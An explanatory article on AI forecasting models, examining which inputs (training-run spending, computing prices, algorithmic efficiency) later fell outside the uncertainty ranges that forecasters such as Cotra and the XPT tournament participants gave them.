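# AI forecasting inputs that later fell outside their stated uncertainty ranges

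## What does it mean for a forecasting input to fall outside its range?

AI forecasting estimates when AI systems will reach a given level of ability, and what will follow. Some forecasters ask experts for a date. Others build a model. They pick quantities they can measure or at least estimate, such as the money companies spend on training, project each one forward, and calculate the year in which the combined total will be enough for that level of ability. The quantities are the model's inputs and the year is its output. Inputs are easier to check than outputs, because most of the predicted years are still in the future. For example, a modeler who predicted in 2020 how fast the price of computing would fall made a claim about every year from 2021 on, and there are now several years of data to check it against.

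Modelers usually give an input as a range because they know they are guessing. For some inputs, the number now lies outside that range. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what kind of number it is and what kind of range the modelers gave, since forecasters use "range" to mean quite different things.

### How a compute-based forecast works

Many of these models start from compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into training an AI system. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. In the simplest form three quantities multiply together:

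effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Spending times computation per dollar gives the physical compute of a training run. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when researchers find a way to train an equally good system with half the operations, which has the same effect as doubling the budget. When each quantity grows by a steady factor every year, the growth factors multiply too. In November 2026, *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, put growth at 3.5x a year for training costs and 1.49x a year for chip performance per dollar. The product is about 5.2x, close to the 5x a year that the dashboard gives for training compute.

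The model's next input is the requirement, which is the effective compute that would be enough for the kind of AI in question. Nobody can look this up. If the requirement is *R*, the present level is *E*, and effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the wait in years is log(*R*/*E*) / log(*g*).

The best-known forecast with this structure is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which she released in 2020 with the post *Draft report on AI timelines*. It forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, Cotra based the computing requirement on six hypotheses about how much computation it took to "train" a human brain. The lowest is based on one person's brain activity up to the age of 32 and has a median of about 10^28 FLOP. The highest covers all the computation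 in nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10^41 FLOP. She weighted the six, gave a 10% probability to all of them being too low, and compared the result with projections of algorithms, computing prices and spending. She estimated a 10% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

Tom Davidson built on this in 2023 with a model of "takeoff", the transition from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes two main changes. Hardware and algorithms improve in response to research spending instead of at a fixed rate, and AI systems do part of the research before they can do all of it, which speeds up the rest.

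### Entering a guess as a distribution

Suppose training compute keeps growing at 5x a year. The other numbers in this example are invented. If better algorithms contribute a further 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year. If the requirement is 10,000 times the effective compute of today's largest run, reaching it takes log(10,000) / log(15) = 3.4 years.

But the modeler does not know that algorithms contribute 3x. Perhaps 3 is the middle of what seems likely, and 1.5 or 6 would be only mildly surprising. The modeler can express this by entering the input as a distribution, which describes how probable each value is. The true value has a 5% chance of being below the 5th percentile, an even chance of being above or below the 50th (the median), and a 5% chance of being above the 95th. A 90% range runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. An 80% range runs from the 10th to the 90th, and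 a forecaster who states one should expect the true value to fall outside it one time in five.

In this example, the 5th and 95th percentiles for algorithmic progress are 1.5x and 6x a year, and the requirement has a 90% range from 100 to 1,000,000 times today's level. Both distributions are lognormal, so a value below half the median is as likely as one above double the median. A Monte Carlo model draws one value at random from each distribution, calculates the time until the requirement is met, and repeats this thousands of times. One draw may pair 2x a year with a requirement of 100,000 times today's level, which gives 5.0 years. Another may pair 4x with 1,000, which gives 2.3 years. The median result is 3.4 years, and 90% of the results lie between 1.6 and 5.6 years.

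If algorithms turned out to contribute 8x a year, that input would fall outside its range, which ends at 6x. But with the requirement at its median, the model would give a date of 2.5 years, well within its original range of 1.6 to 5.6 years. The original range includes this date because the requirement was so uncertain, so a plausible output is poor evidence that the inputs were right. If the modeler had treated the requirement as known, the range of dates would have been 2.7 to 4.6 years, and 2.5 would have fallen outside it.

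### Time horizon and uplift

Newer forecasting models also use inputs that describe what AI systems can do. The main one is the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR timed human experts on a set of tasks and then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long experts take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

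This measure is an input to part of the forecast behind AI 2027, a scenario in which a leading company develops a "superhuman coder" in 2027. Such a system can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, far faster and more cheaply. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Jurkovic's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs was 1.5 months of work, or about 250 hours, which is ten doublings longer. Ten doublings would take 45 months at their median of 4.5 months per doubling, and 25 or 90 months at the ends of their 80% range, 2.5 and 9 months. The full model gives an earlier date on average, because it allows for doublings that get quicker and for AI speeding up its own development.

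That last effect involves uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up a kind of work. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, an uplift of 1.8x.

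### Four things that go by the name of "range"

A predictive interval is a claim about a future value. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that would be measured on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 and her 80th about 40. This forecast can be scored because it specifies a quantity, a date and a 60% probability that the value will fall between the 20th and 80th percentiles. We learn little from scoring a very wide interval, such as Lifland's 80% range of one month to 1,200 years for the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs.

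The confidence interval of a past trend looks much like a predictive interval but supports a weaker claim, because it measures only how precisely the data determine an average. In the simplest case, with *n* independent yearly growth rates whose spread is *s*, the uncertainty about the average shrinks as *s*/√*n*, while the uncertainty about next year's rate is *s*√(1 + 1/*n*) and can never fall below *s*. With sixteen years of data, the predictive interval is about four times as wide as the confidence interval, and allowing for the chance that the trend itself changes would make it wider still.

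In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI used data from 2010 to June 2020 to estimate how fast training compute grew. The estimate was 3.2x a year for notable models, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7x to 3.8x, and 6.9x a year for the largest models of their day, with an interval of 5.9x to 8.0x. Between GPT-3 in May 2020 (about 3×10^23 FLOP) and Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023 (about 5×10^25 FLOP), compute grew a little over 4x a year, which is above the whole of the first interval and below the whole of the second. Neither estimate was wrong about the decade it described. A careful forecaster in 2020 would have noticed that the two disagreed and used a range of about 3x to 7x, as Epoch AI suggests, which contains the later growth rate.

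Scenario bounds have no stated probability. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the cost of hardware for the largest training run in 2030 at $30 billion in a "conservative" scenario, $200 billion in a median one and $1 trillion in an "aggressive" one. The report describes the outer two as plausible extremes, which might mean one chance in ten or one in a hundred. It also gives 80% intervals for the number of models in each scenario, but these reflect only uncertainty about hardware price-performance, the length of training runs and how compute is spread across models. Investment is fixed within each scenario, so a count might fall outside its interval because investment differed from the assumed level.

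A range's label doesn't show whether it can be scored as a probability range. Davidson guessed that by the time AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks, it would speed up AI research by 1.3x "conservatively" and 1.8x "somewhat aggressively". He put about 15% on an effect smaller than 1.3x and about 30% on one larger than 1.8x, so the two guesses make a range of about 55% that can be scored. Lifland and Jurkovic's chart of benchmark scores has an "80% CI", but it reflects only uncertainty about the highest attainable score, and they warn that it "is not meant to represent an epistemic state".

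The last kind of range is the spread of answers among respondents, which measures disagreement. *Timelines Forecast* gives overall median dates for the superhuman coder of 2030 from Lifland, 2028 from Jurkovic and 2033 from a group of three professional forecasters. These medians span five years, but Jurkovic's 80% range ran from 2026 to 2040, and the other two 80% ranges ran past 2050. A reader who took "2028 to 2033" as the uncertainty range would have been far more confident than any of the forecasters. Readers of large expert surveys can easily make the same mistake by treating the middle half of respondents' dates as a range with a 50% probability.

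### What counts as a miss

Strictly, a miss is an observed value that falls outside a range with a stated probability, when the range and the observation define the quantity in the same way. Several famous errors in AI forecasting do not meet these conditions.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her time-horizon forecast much too low seven weeks after making it. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier, and Cotra now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. She may well have been right, but in March the forecast date was still ten months away, so her revision reflected a change of opinion rather than an outcome. METR's estimate was also very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which extended past both ends of her forecast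 range, because METR had too few long tasks to tell strong models apart. Even in December, an estimate that imprecise could hardly have shown the forecast to be wrong.

A result can also fall outside a forecast's range without contradicting the forecast, if the two measure different things. Jurkovic guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress would run 5% to 60% faster than in 2024 once AI systems had mastered a certain set of research tasks. METR's 1.8x is above that range but isn't a miss, because METR compared two AI models on a single optimization task, while Jurkovic was guessing at the pace of a whole field.

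Some quantities can't be observed directly, so a new number is a re-estimate. This is partly true of time horizons. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the current version keeps the original method but uses a larger set of tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 models with a more flexible statistical method. He found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A system's estimated horizon can therefore change even when the system hasn't. Algorithmic efficiency is even harder to observe, because researchers have to infer it by comparing systems from different years. If a re-estimate falls outside the old range, the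 range may have been too narrow or the new method may be wrong. The re-estimate should be given weight in proportion to how much better the new method is, and recorded in a separate column from the misses.

A shift in surveyed opinion is even weaker evidence that an input fell outside its range. If the median expert forecast for human-level AI moves ten years earlier between two surveys, the event still hasn't happened, so there is no outcome to check the ranges against. The shift does show that the earlier answers were unstable, which matters to anyone who used them in a plan or model.

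An input given as a single value has no stated precision, so it can't strictly fall outside its range, but it can still distort a forecast. Cotra gave the compute requirement a very wide distribution but treated several other inputs less carefully. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) quotes a complaint by Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research that the model was overconfident because it treated core variables, including algorithmic efficiency, as single fixed values. Cotra had said openly in 2020 that many of her inputs "aren't pinned down well", but this caveat did little to help the model's users. In the invented example above, replacing the range for algorithms with a fixed 1.3x a year moves the median from 3.4 years to 4.9. Running the simulation more times would not help, because every draw would use the same 1.3.

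## How far did spending on training runs and the price of computing depart from forecasts?

The clearest miss was on the cost of the largest training run up to the end of 2024. The forecast comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts, mostly on existential risks, and 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. They worked in teams, debated in writing, and could revise their answers until October 31. Question 46 asked how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

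The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $35 million, with a 90% range of about $10 million to $70 million. The actual figure was probably in the hundreds of millions.

### How the tournament's range was built

Each forecaster gave a 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentile for each date. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares these answers with the inputs of Cotra's biological anchors model. The 90% range runs from the median of all the 5th percentiles to the median of all the 95th percentiles. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the questions Hadshar used.

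A range built from median end points describes a typical forecaster and leaves out the unusual ones. Suppose three people give 90% ranges of $5–40 million, $10–70 million and $20–500 million. The median end points are $10 million and $70 million, so the combined range excludes the third person's higher estimates. Averaging the three people's probabilities instead would give a range that extends much higher. A cost above $70 million therefore doesn't show that every superforecaster was wrong. Because $70 million is the median of their 95th percentiles, about half of them put theirs at that level or higher, and a few may have gone high enough to include the actual cost.

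Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports a higher median for the experts, $60 million. Only 14 to 19 experts answered the questions in that comparison, and only five to seven of those were AI specialists.

### What the largest runs cost

AI companies rarely publish the cost of a training run, so outsiders estimate it. Denain and Wu (2026) describe the usual method in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They divide the number of operations in the run by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiply the resulting chip-hours by the hourly rental price. A chip never runs at its peak speed throughout a run, so they scale the peak down by a utilization rate. Other methods spread the purchase price of the hardware over its useful life and add the cost of electricity.

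Critics of the tournament mention GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, more than any other training run. In 2023, Epoch AI estimated its cost at $43 million to $50 million. By those estimates, as Hadshar points out, the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 was already too low when they submitted it. But $50 million is within their uncertainty range.

Spending on later training runs did depart from forecasts. Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10^26 FLOP. xAI released it in February 2025, so much of its training must have taken place in 2024. Denain and Wu base their calculation on a chip with a peak of 9.89×10^14 operations a second. At 35% utilization and $2 an hour per chip, 10^26 operations would cost about $160 million. At 50% utilization, which is above their range, and $1.50 an hour, the bottom of their price range, the cost would still be $84 million.

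OpenAI's spending also suggests that at least one training run cost more than $70 million. Denain and Wu estimate that the company spent roughly $500 million in 2024 on final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. If every run had cost less than $70 million, OpenAI would have needed at least seven runs, nearly all close to that limit, to spend that much. That is hard to believe because its models differ so much in size.

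There is no official outcome to compare with these estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known outcomes. It discusses AI benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad but reports no outcome for compute spending. The rules of question 46 called for a panel of experts to decide the answer if no authoritative source existed, and they counted unreleased models. Including secret runs or reading "experiment" more broadly could only raise the final figure, so the direction of the miss is certain even though its size is not.

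### Cotra's path to a billion dollars

Two years before the tournament, Cotra had forecast far more spending. She thought it "quite likely" that someone would complete a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. For 2025, her main estimate was $1 billion and her conservative estimate was $300 million. She gave no probabilities for the 2025 figures, so they are scenario bounds.

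The early milestones look too high. GPT-3, the best-known large model of 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million. Estimates for GPT-4, trained a year after the 2021 date of the $80 million milestone, are little more than half that amount. Cotra's forecasts also covered unpublished runs. In 2020 she guessed that the largest of these was already two to eight times the size of AlphaStar, a game-playing system from Google's DeepMind, and had cost $2 million to $8 million. Nobody outside the companies can rule out a secret $80 million run in 2021, which would have met the milestone, but no evidence of one has come to light.

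For 2025 the best comparison is Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s to train it, which would cost $490 million at rental prices of about $2 an hour. A second calculation, from hardware depreciation plus the cost of power, gives the same figure. Both calculations use the same estimate of chip-hours, which depends on xAI's often vague public statements, so their agreement confirms only the hourly price. If that estimate is right, the largest known run of 2025 cost about half of Cotra's main value and well over her conservative one. Her values are in 2020 dollars, so the shortfall from her main value is somewhat larger after adjusting for inflation.

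Cotra's starting figure for 2020 was several times too high, but her forecast growth rate was about right. She forecast a rise from $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, which implies growth of 2.7x a year if the $1 billion is reached at the start of 2025, or 2.2x if it is reached at the end. The estimated cost rose about 2.5x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found growth of 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0x to 3.1x.

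This favorable result depends on the starting point. Her report described spending on the path to $1 billion as doubling about every six months, or growing 4x a year. That rate matches a start in early 2020 from AlphaStar's cost of about $1 million, since ten doublings in five years multiply spending by about a thousand. From that starting point, her growth rate was also too fast. By 2022 she had some doubts, calling a billion-dollar run by 2025 "a little less likely" after a slump in technology stocks.

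It isn't clear whether any developer has passed $1 billion since. If costs had grown 2.4x a year from Grok 4's $490 million, they would have reached $1 billion about ten months later, in the spring of 2026. But in mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, when it was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. The database could easily be missing a billion-dollar run, because it can include only runs that outsiders have enough information to estimate.

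### One run or a laboratory's whole budget

The final training run accounts for a small part of what a laboratory spends on developing models. Before it, researchers test ideas at smaller scales, generate training data, and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public.

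If question 46 had asked about a laboratory's total research compute, the superforecasters' upper limit would have been about 70 times too low instead of a few times too low. Cotra's forecast would also have been too low rather than too high. In 2024, OpenAI spent five times what she had forecast for 2025, and Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which cites press accounts.

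Cotra's forecast was for a single run, so it is fair to compare it with the cost of single runs. She separately guessed that a whole project, including salaries and data, would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for its final run. Counting only compute, the shares above imply multiples of about 4 for MiniMax, 8 for Z.ai and 10 for OpenAI. These are totals for companies with several projects each, so they overstate the multiple for any one project. Still, her guess looks reasonable and perhaps a little low.

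In Cotra's model, though, this input stood for the amount a developer would be willing to pay for a run that might produce transformative AI, so the total budget is relevant too. OpenAI could have afforded a $1 billion run in 2024 with a fifth of its research compute, but it chose to spend the money in other ways. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that developers want to be sure they have the algorithm right before they commit to a long and costly run. On this view, Cotra overestimated how much companies would spend on one run and underestimated how much they had available.

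AI companies' compute budgets have kept growing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It puts annual growth at 4x for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026. These sums include the cost of running models for customers, so they aren't directly comparable with forecasts about training. But they make it less likely that a lack of money has kept single training runs below $1 billion.

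### Growth up to 2050

Hadshar also calculated the growth rate implied by the answers to question 46. The superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending on the largest training run doubles every 8.4 years, and the low and high ends give doubling times of 11.2 and 6.7 years. Nobody in the tournament forecast a doubling time directly.

A doubling every 8.4 years is growth of 8.6% a year. At 2.4x a year, costs double in less than ten months. Extrapolating from the 2024 figures gives a superforecaster median of about $300 million for 2050, with the top of their range at about $1 billion. If the Grok 4 estimate is right, xAI passed the 2050 median in 2025.

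The growth rate can't yet be called a miss as well, because the forecast is for an average over 26 years, of which two have passed. Suppose the largest run cost $200 million at the end of 2024, rises to $2 billion by 2028, and then stays there. Spending would have grown tenfold in 26 years, doubling every 7.8 years on average, which is well inside the range for growth. The 2050 cost would still be twice the top of the superforecasters' range. Growth also has to slow at some point, because at 2.4x a year from $490 million, one training run would cost as much as the world's whole annual output by about 2040.

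Cotra built this slowdown into her model. She reasoned that by 2040 a company could pay about $100 billion for the compute of a transformative run, because the largest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash and could borrow against market values of around $1 trillion. To reach that level from $1 billion in 2025, spending would have to double roughly every two years. Later she capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, citing the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program as precedents. From 2025 onwards, she assumed spending would double every 2.5 years, or grow 32% a year. Company budgets are now growing far faster than that, but the largest known run hasn't grown since Grok 4, so it is also too early to judge her forecast.

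In May 2023 Epoch AI released the Direct Approach, an interactive model of when transformative AI will arrive. Hadshar reports that its default 80% range for yearly growth in spending was 34% to 91.4%, based on past trends. From GPT-4 to Grok 4 the estimated cost of a training run rose by roughly 110% to 130% a year, so even a range based on past trends has been too low so far, though two uncertain cost estimates are not enough to judge a forecast about decades of growth. The superforecasters' implied range of 6.4% to 11% is entirely below the Direct Approach range.

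### The price of computing

Question 47 asked for the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of one GFLOPS with a widely used processor. One GFLOPS is a billion operations a second, so this is the price of a machine's capacity. Cotra's model instead uses the number of operations that a dollar buys. Converting between the two requires assumptions about how long the machine will run and how much of its capacity will be used.

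A chip that costs $30,000, runs at 10^15 operations a second and lasts three years (the price and lifetime are invented) performs about 3×10^18 operations per dollar at full speed, or 1.1×10^18 at 35% utilization. The buyer also has to pay for more than the chip. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* attributes 15–22% of costs to other server components, 9–13% to the network that links the machines, and 2–6% to energy. Large buyers pay less than the retail price, which raises the number of operations per dollar. Depending on how they treat these factors, two analysts' estimates for the same chip can differ by a factor of three or more.

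Hadshar converted the answers to question 47 into operations per dollar. The table lists the results alongside Cotra's two forecasts, an Epoch AI estimate from 2023, and a figure for Grok 4 obtained by dividing its roughly 5×10^26 operations by $490 million.

| Source | FLOP per dollar | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 forecast for 2025 | 4.0×10^17 | Achieved in training, at rental prices |
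| Cotra's 2022 forecast for 2025 | 3.8×10^18 | Achieved in training, at large buyers' prices |
| XPT superforecasters, end of 2024 | 7.0×10^17 (90% range 3.6×10^17 to 1.5×10^18) | Chip at its retail price |
| Epoch AI's estimate in 2023 | 4.2×10^18 | Best chip's performance for its price |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 1.0×10^18 | Achieved in training, at rental prices |

The superforecasters' range was too low for the question as the tournament asked it. Epoch AI's estimate was nearly three times the top of that range with more than a year still to go, and later price increases can't change this because the question used the lowest price reached by a given date. Hadshar concluded that Cotra's 2022 forecast would "necessarily prove more accurate". She suggested that the two forecasts differed mostly because Cotra allowed for large buyers, who Cotra said pay two to three times less. But the forecasts differ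 by a factor of 5.4, so that discount leaves about a factor of two unexplained.

The comparison changes when it uses the computation that a developer actually obtained. Grok 4's figure is inside the superforecasters' range and not far from their median. It is 2.5 times Cotra's 2020 forecast and about a quarter of her 2022 one. Cotra raised her forecast almost tenfold in 2022 for three reasons. Nvidia's A100 chip was two to three times better per dollar than the V100 she had used, large companies got the discount just mentioned, and developers had raised utilization from about a third to about a half. Each correction was sensible at the time. But she started from a V100 that rented for about $1 an hour, and Epoch AI's price for an H100 is about twice that, which offset part of the gain from better chips.

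The superforecasters' answer was still too high, because the question was about the price of a chip. But a modeler who used their number for the cost of real training would have come closer than one who used Cotra's revised number, because omitting the losses between peak and achieved performance roughly cancelled the superforecasters' error. The Grok 4 figure covers one company's run and depends on two uncertain estimates, so an error of a factor of two either way would not be surprising.

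The superforecasters' answers imply that the price of computing will halve every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050, with a range of 2.6 to 7.5 years. Cotra assumed a halving every 2.5 years. Epoch AI's current dashboard shows an improvement of 1.49x a year, or a halving every 1.7 years, which is faster than either forecast. In 2023, however, Epoch AI's trend for the best chips was a halving every three years. Much of the disagreement between Cotra and the tournament is about whether new technologies such as optical computing will replace today's chips, which can't be checked yet. Cotra described her hardware forecasts as the estimates in her report "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because hardware specialists had detailed forecasts that she hadn't read.

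### What the forecasters wrote, and what they could have known

The teams in the tournament had to write down their reasons, which Hadshar quotes at length. On prices, one team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article linked in the question, so they predicted prices for 2024 that were worse than those already available in 2022.

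The most common way to forecast spending was to multiply the current cost by a modest factor. One team wrote that the cost of training "seems to have been stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years". Another checked an older trend of very fast growth and found that it implied a run costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion in 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. The trend had failed, and the team was right to distrust it. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or to a limit on how long a single run can sensibly last. Several argued that a shortage of text would limit the size of language models, and one forecaster expected that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from earlier in 2022.

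The forecasters who expected higher spending followed Cotra in considering what companies could afford and what a successful system would be worth to them. They also mentioned competition between rich companies. Discussion did little to win others over to their view. The experts started with much higher forecasts of 2030 spending than the superforecasters but lowered them as the tournament went on, while the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly.

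The $10 million baseline contributed more to the error than the multiplier did. Growing from $10 million in October 2022 to $35 million at the end of 2024 requires an increase of about 1.8x a year, which is not unreasonably slow. Even at the historical rate of 2.4x a year, a forecaster who started from $10 million would have predicted $67 million, just inside the range. The same growth from GPT-4's $43 million gives almost $290 million. Cotra had warned in 2020 that companies would complete their largest runs well before the public heard of them, and by October 2022 GPT-4 had been trained but not announced.

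Defenders of the forecasts attribute the misses more to bad luck than to bad judgment. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and before Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in 2023. Outsiders had no serious information yet about the cost of GPT-4, and the Epoch AI studies that later made the answers look so poor didn't exist. This is a fair defense of the median but a weaker one of the range, because a 95th percentile should allow for unpublished runs and for a surge of interest within two years.

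Critics reply that some of the evidence was public. Microsoft had announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it in compute, according to one critic. The announcement alone doesn't show that a run costing hundreds of millions was on the way, because the money didn't all go into one run. But a forecaster who guessed that a tenth of the $500 million in compute would go into a final run, the share that Denain and Wu later found for OpenAI in 2024, would have started from $50 million, very close to the later estimates for GPT-4. The same 3.5-fold increase that takes $10 million to $35 million would then have given $175 million for the end of 2024.

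## Why was algorithmic progress so badly estimated?

Algorithmic efficiency is the third factor in effective compute, and unlike spending or chip prices, it can't be read from financial records. Cotra's model had it growing about 1.3x a year, whereas more recent estimates are close to 3x. She took her starting figure from a study of image classifiers and lowered it, but most of the evidence since has pointed to faster progress. Nobody has observed the true rate, and a 2025 study suggests there may not be a single one, because the gain depends on how much computation goes into a system.

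### Counting operations to a fixed score

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by holding performance constant. They pick a score that an early system reached, train later systems to the same score, and count the operations each system needed. If a network from 2016 needs a quarter of the operations that a network from 2012 needed, algorithms have improved fourfold, regardless of changes in chips. The halving time is how long the count takes to fall by half. With a halving time of *h* months, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/*h*) a year, so 12 months is 2x a year and 6 months is 4x.

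For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained a series of later networks, mostly from public code, and recorded how much computation each took to match the score of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures. Six networks, counting AlexNet, had been the most efficient of their time. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times fewer operations than AlexNet, and the last of the six, EfficientNet-b0 from 2019, needed 44 times fewer. The trend through the six points is a halving of the required computation every 16 months, or efficiency growth of 1.7x a year. At the original rate of Moore's law, chips would have improved by a factor of 11 over the same seven years.

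Hernandez and Brown gave no interval for their 16-month estimate, but small choices changed their result a good deal. Smoothing the schedule that controls how much a network changes at each training step raised the measured efficiency of many networks by a factor of 2 to 4. AlexNet's designers trained it for 90 passes through the data, although 62 passes gave nearly the same accuracy. If they had stopped at 62, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

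The rate also varied between tasks. In machine translation, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times fewer operations, a halving time of six months. In the board game Go, AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero one year later with eight times fewer operations, a halving time of four months. Hernandez and Brown gave the Go result less weight because it came from a single research group over a short period.

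They also thought their main figure was probably too low. Their count starts when AlexNet first reached the score, so it leaves out the earlier progress that made the score attainable. Scaling up the methods of 2011 to AlexNet's level might have taken an enormous amount of computation, and nobody had tried. They suggested that such gains could amount to a factor of 100 or more.

### How Cotra arrived at two years or more

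Cotra used the 16-month halving time as her main evidence. She also used Paul Christiano's summary of a 2013 study by Katja Grace, which covered six fields, mostly before the rise of deep learning. Christiano thought Grace's results were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. From these figures Cotra estimated a halving time of 2 to 3.5 years, or algorithmic progress of 1.2x to 1.4x a year. She used a different value for each of her six hypotheses about the computing requirement, because algorithms should have less room to reduce a requirement that was already low.

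She gives two reasons for lengthening the halving time, in a passage that Alexander quotes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The first is that ImageNet is a narrow problem with a clear score, and large groups of researchers had worked directly on improving it. Nobody could do that for transformative AI, because nobody had trained such a system, so progress would have to come indirectly, from improvements to image classifiers or language models that happened to carry over. The second is that transformative AI might depend on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control, and halving the total would then require progress on all of them.

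Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this than on any of the model's other main components, of which there were four in total. She saw "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment and expected some readers to prefer a shorter halving time than the studies gave.

Hadshar estimates that Cotra's adjustment multiplied the halving time by about 1.7. If Cotra had used the 16-month halving time unchanged, her model would have had algorithms improving 1.7x a year, still far below 3x. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap between 1.3x and 3x, and the 16-month figure for the rest.

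A reader of the same paper could have argued for adjusting the other way. Cotra was forecasting a capability that didn't exist yet, and Hernandez and Brown expected the largest gains in such cases. Their translation results also showed halving times much shorter than 16 months, and translation is closer than image classification to what language models do. Those results were good evidence about uncertainty, though they would have been a poor basis for a central estimate, since each compares only two systems and the later one was an exceptional advance. A range of halving times from six months to three years would have included nearly every estimate Cotra had read, as well as the later ones.

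### Fitting one curve to many models

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, stayed with ImageNet but dropped the fixed score. They collected published results for 124 classifiers, left out re-implementations, and fitted one equation to all of them. It predicts accuracy from how much computation and data went into a model and from the year of publication. The part for computation is:

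log(effective compute) = *a* + *b* × (year − 2012) + *c* × log(compute)

A later model can match an earlier one with less computation because the year term makes up the difference. One year of progress adds *b*, and doubling the computation adds *c* × log(2), so progress has the same effect as doubling the computation every log(2) × *c*/*b* years. The central estimates were 0.159 for *b* and 0.154 for *c*, which gives 0.67 years, or eight months. Refitting the equation to resampled versions of the data gave an average of 8.95 months.

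The 95% interval for the halving time ran from 3.55 to 25.40 months. Over five years, the slow end gives a fivefold gain and the fast end gives a gain of more than 100,000-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu also assumed a constant pace because they had too little data to estimate a changing one, and they warned readers not to conclude that the pace had been constant.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) covers the systems that forecasters of advanced AI care most about. It used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 on Wikitext and Penn Treebank, two collections of English text used to test how well a model predicts words. It added a term for algorithmic progress to the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size and training data. It estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with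 a 95% interval of around 5 to 14 months. Growth in computation still contributed more than algorithms did to the improvement over the period.

Epoch AI currently estimates a threefold gain a year, which is a halving time of 7.6 months. The three results (nine, eight and 7.6 months) are close, but they are not fully independent. Erdil and Besiroglu both worked at Epoch AI and helped write the study of language models, which took a similar approach. If this approach has a bias, all three figures could share it.

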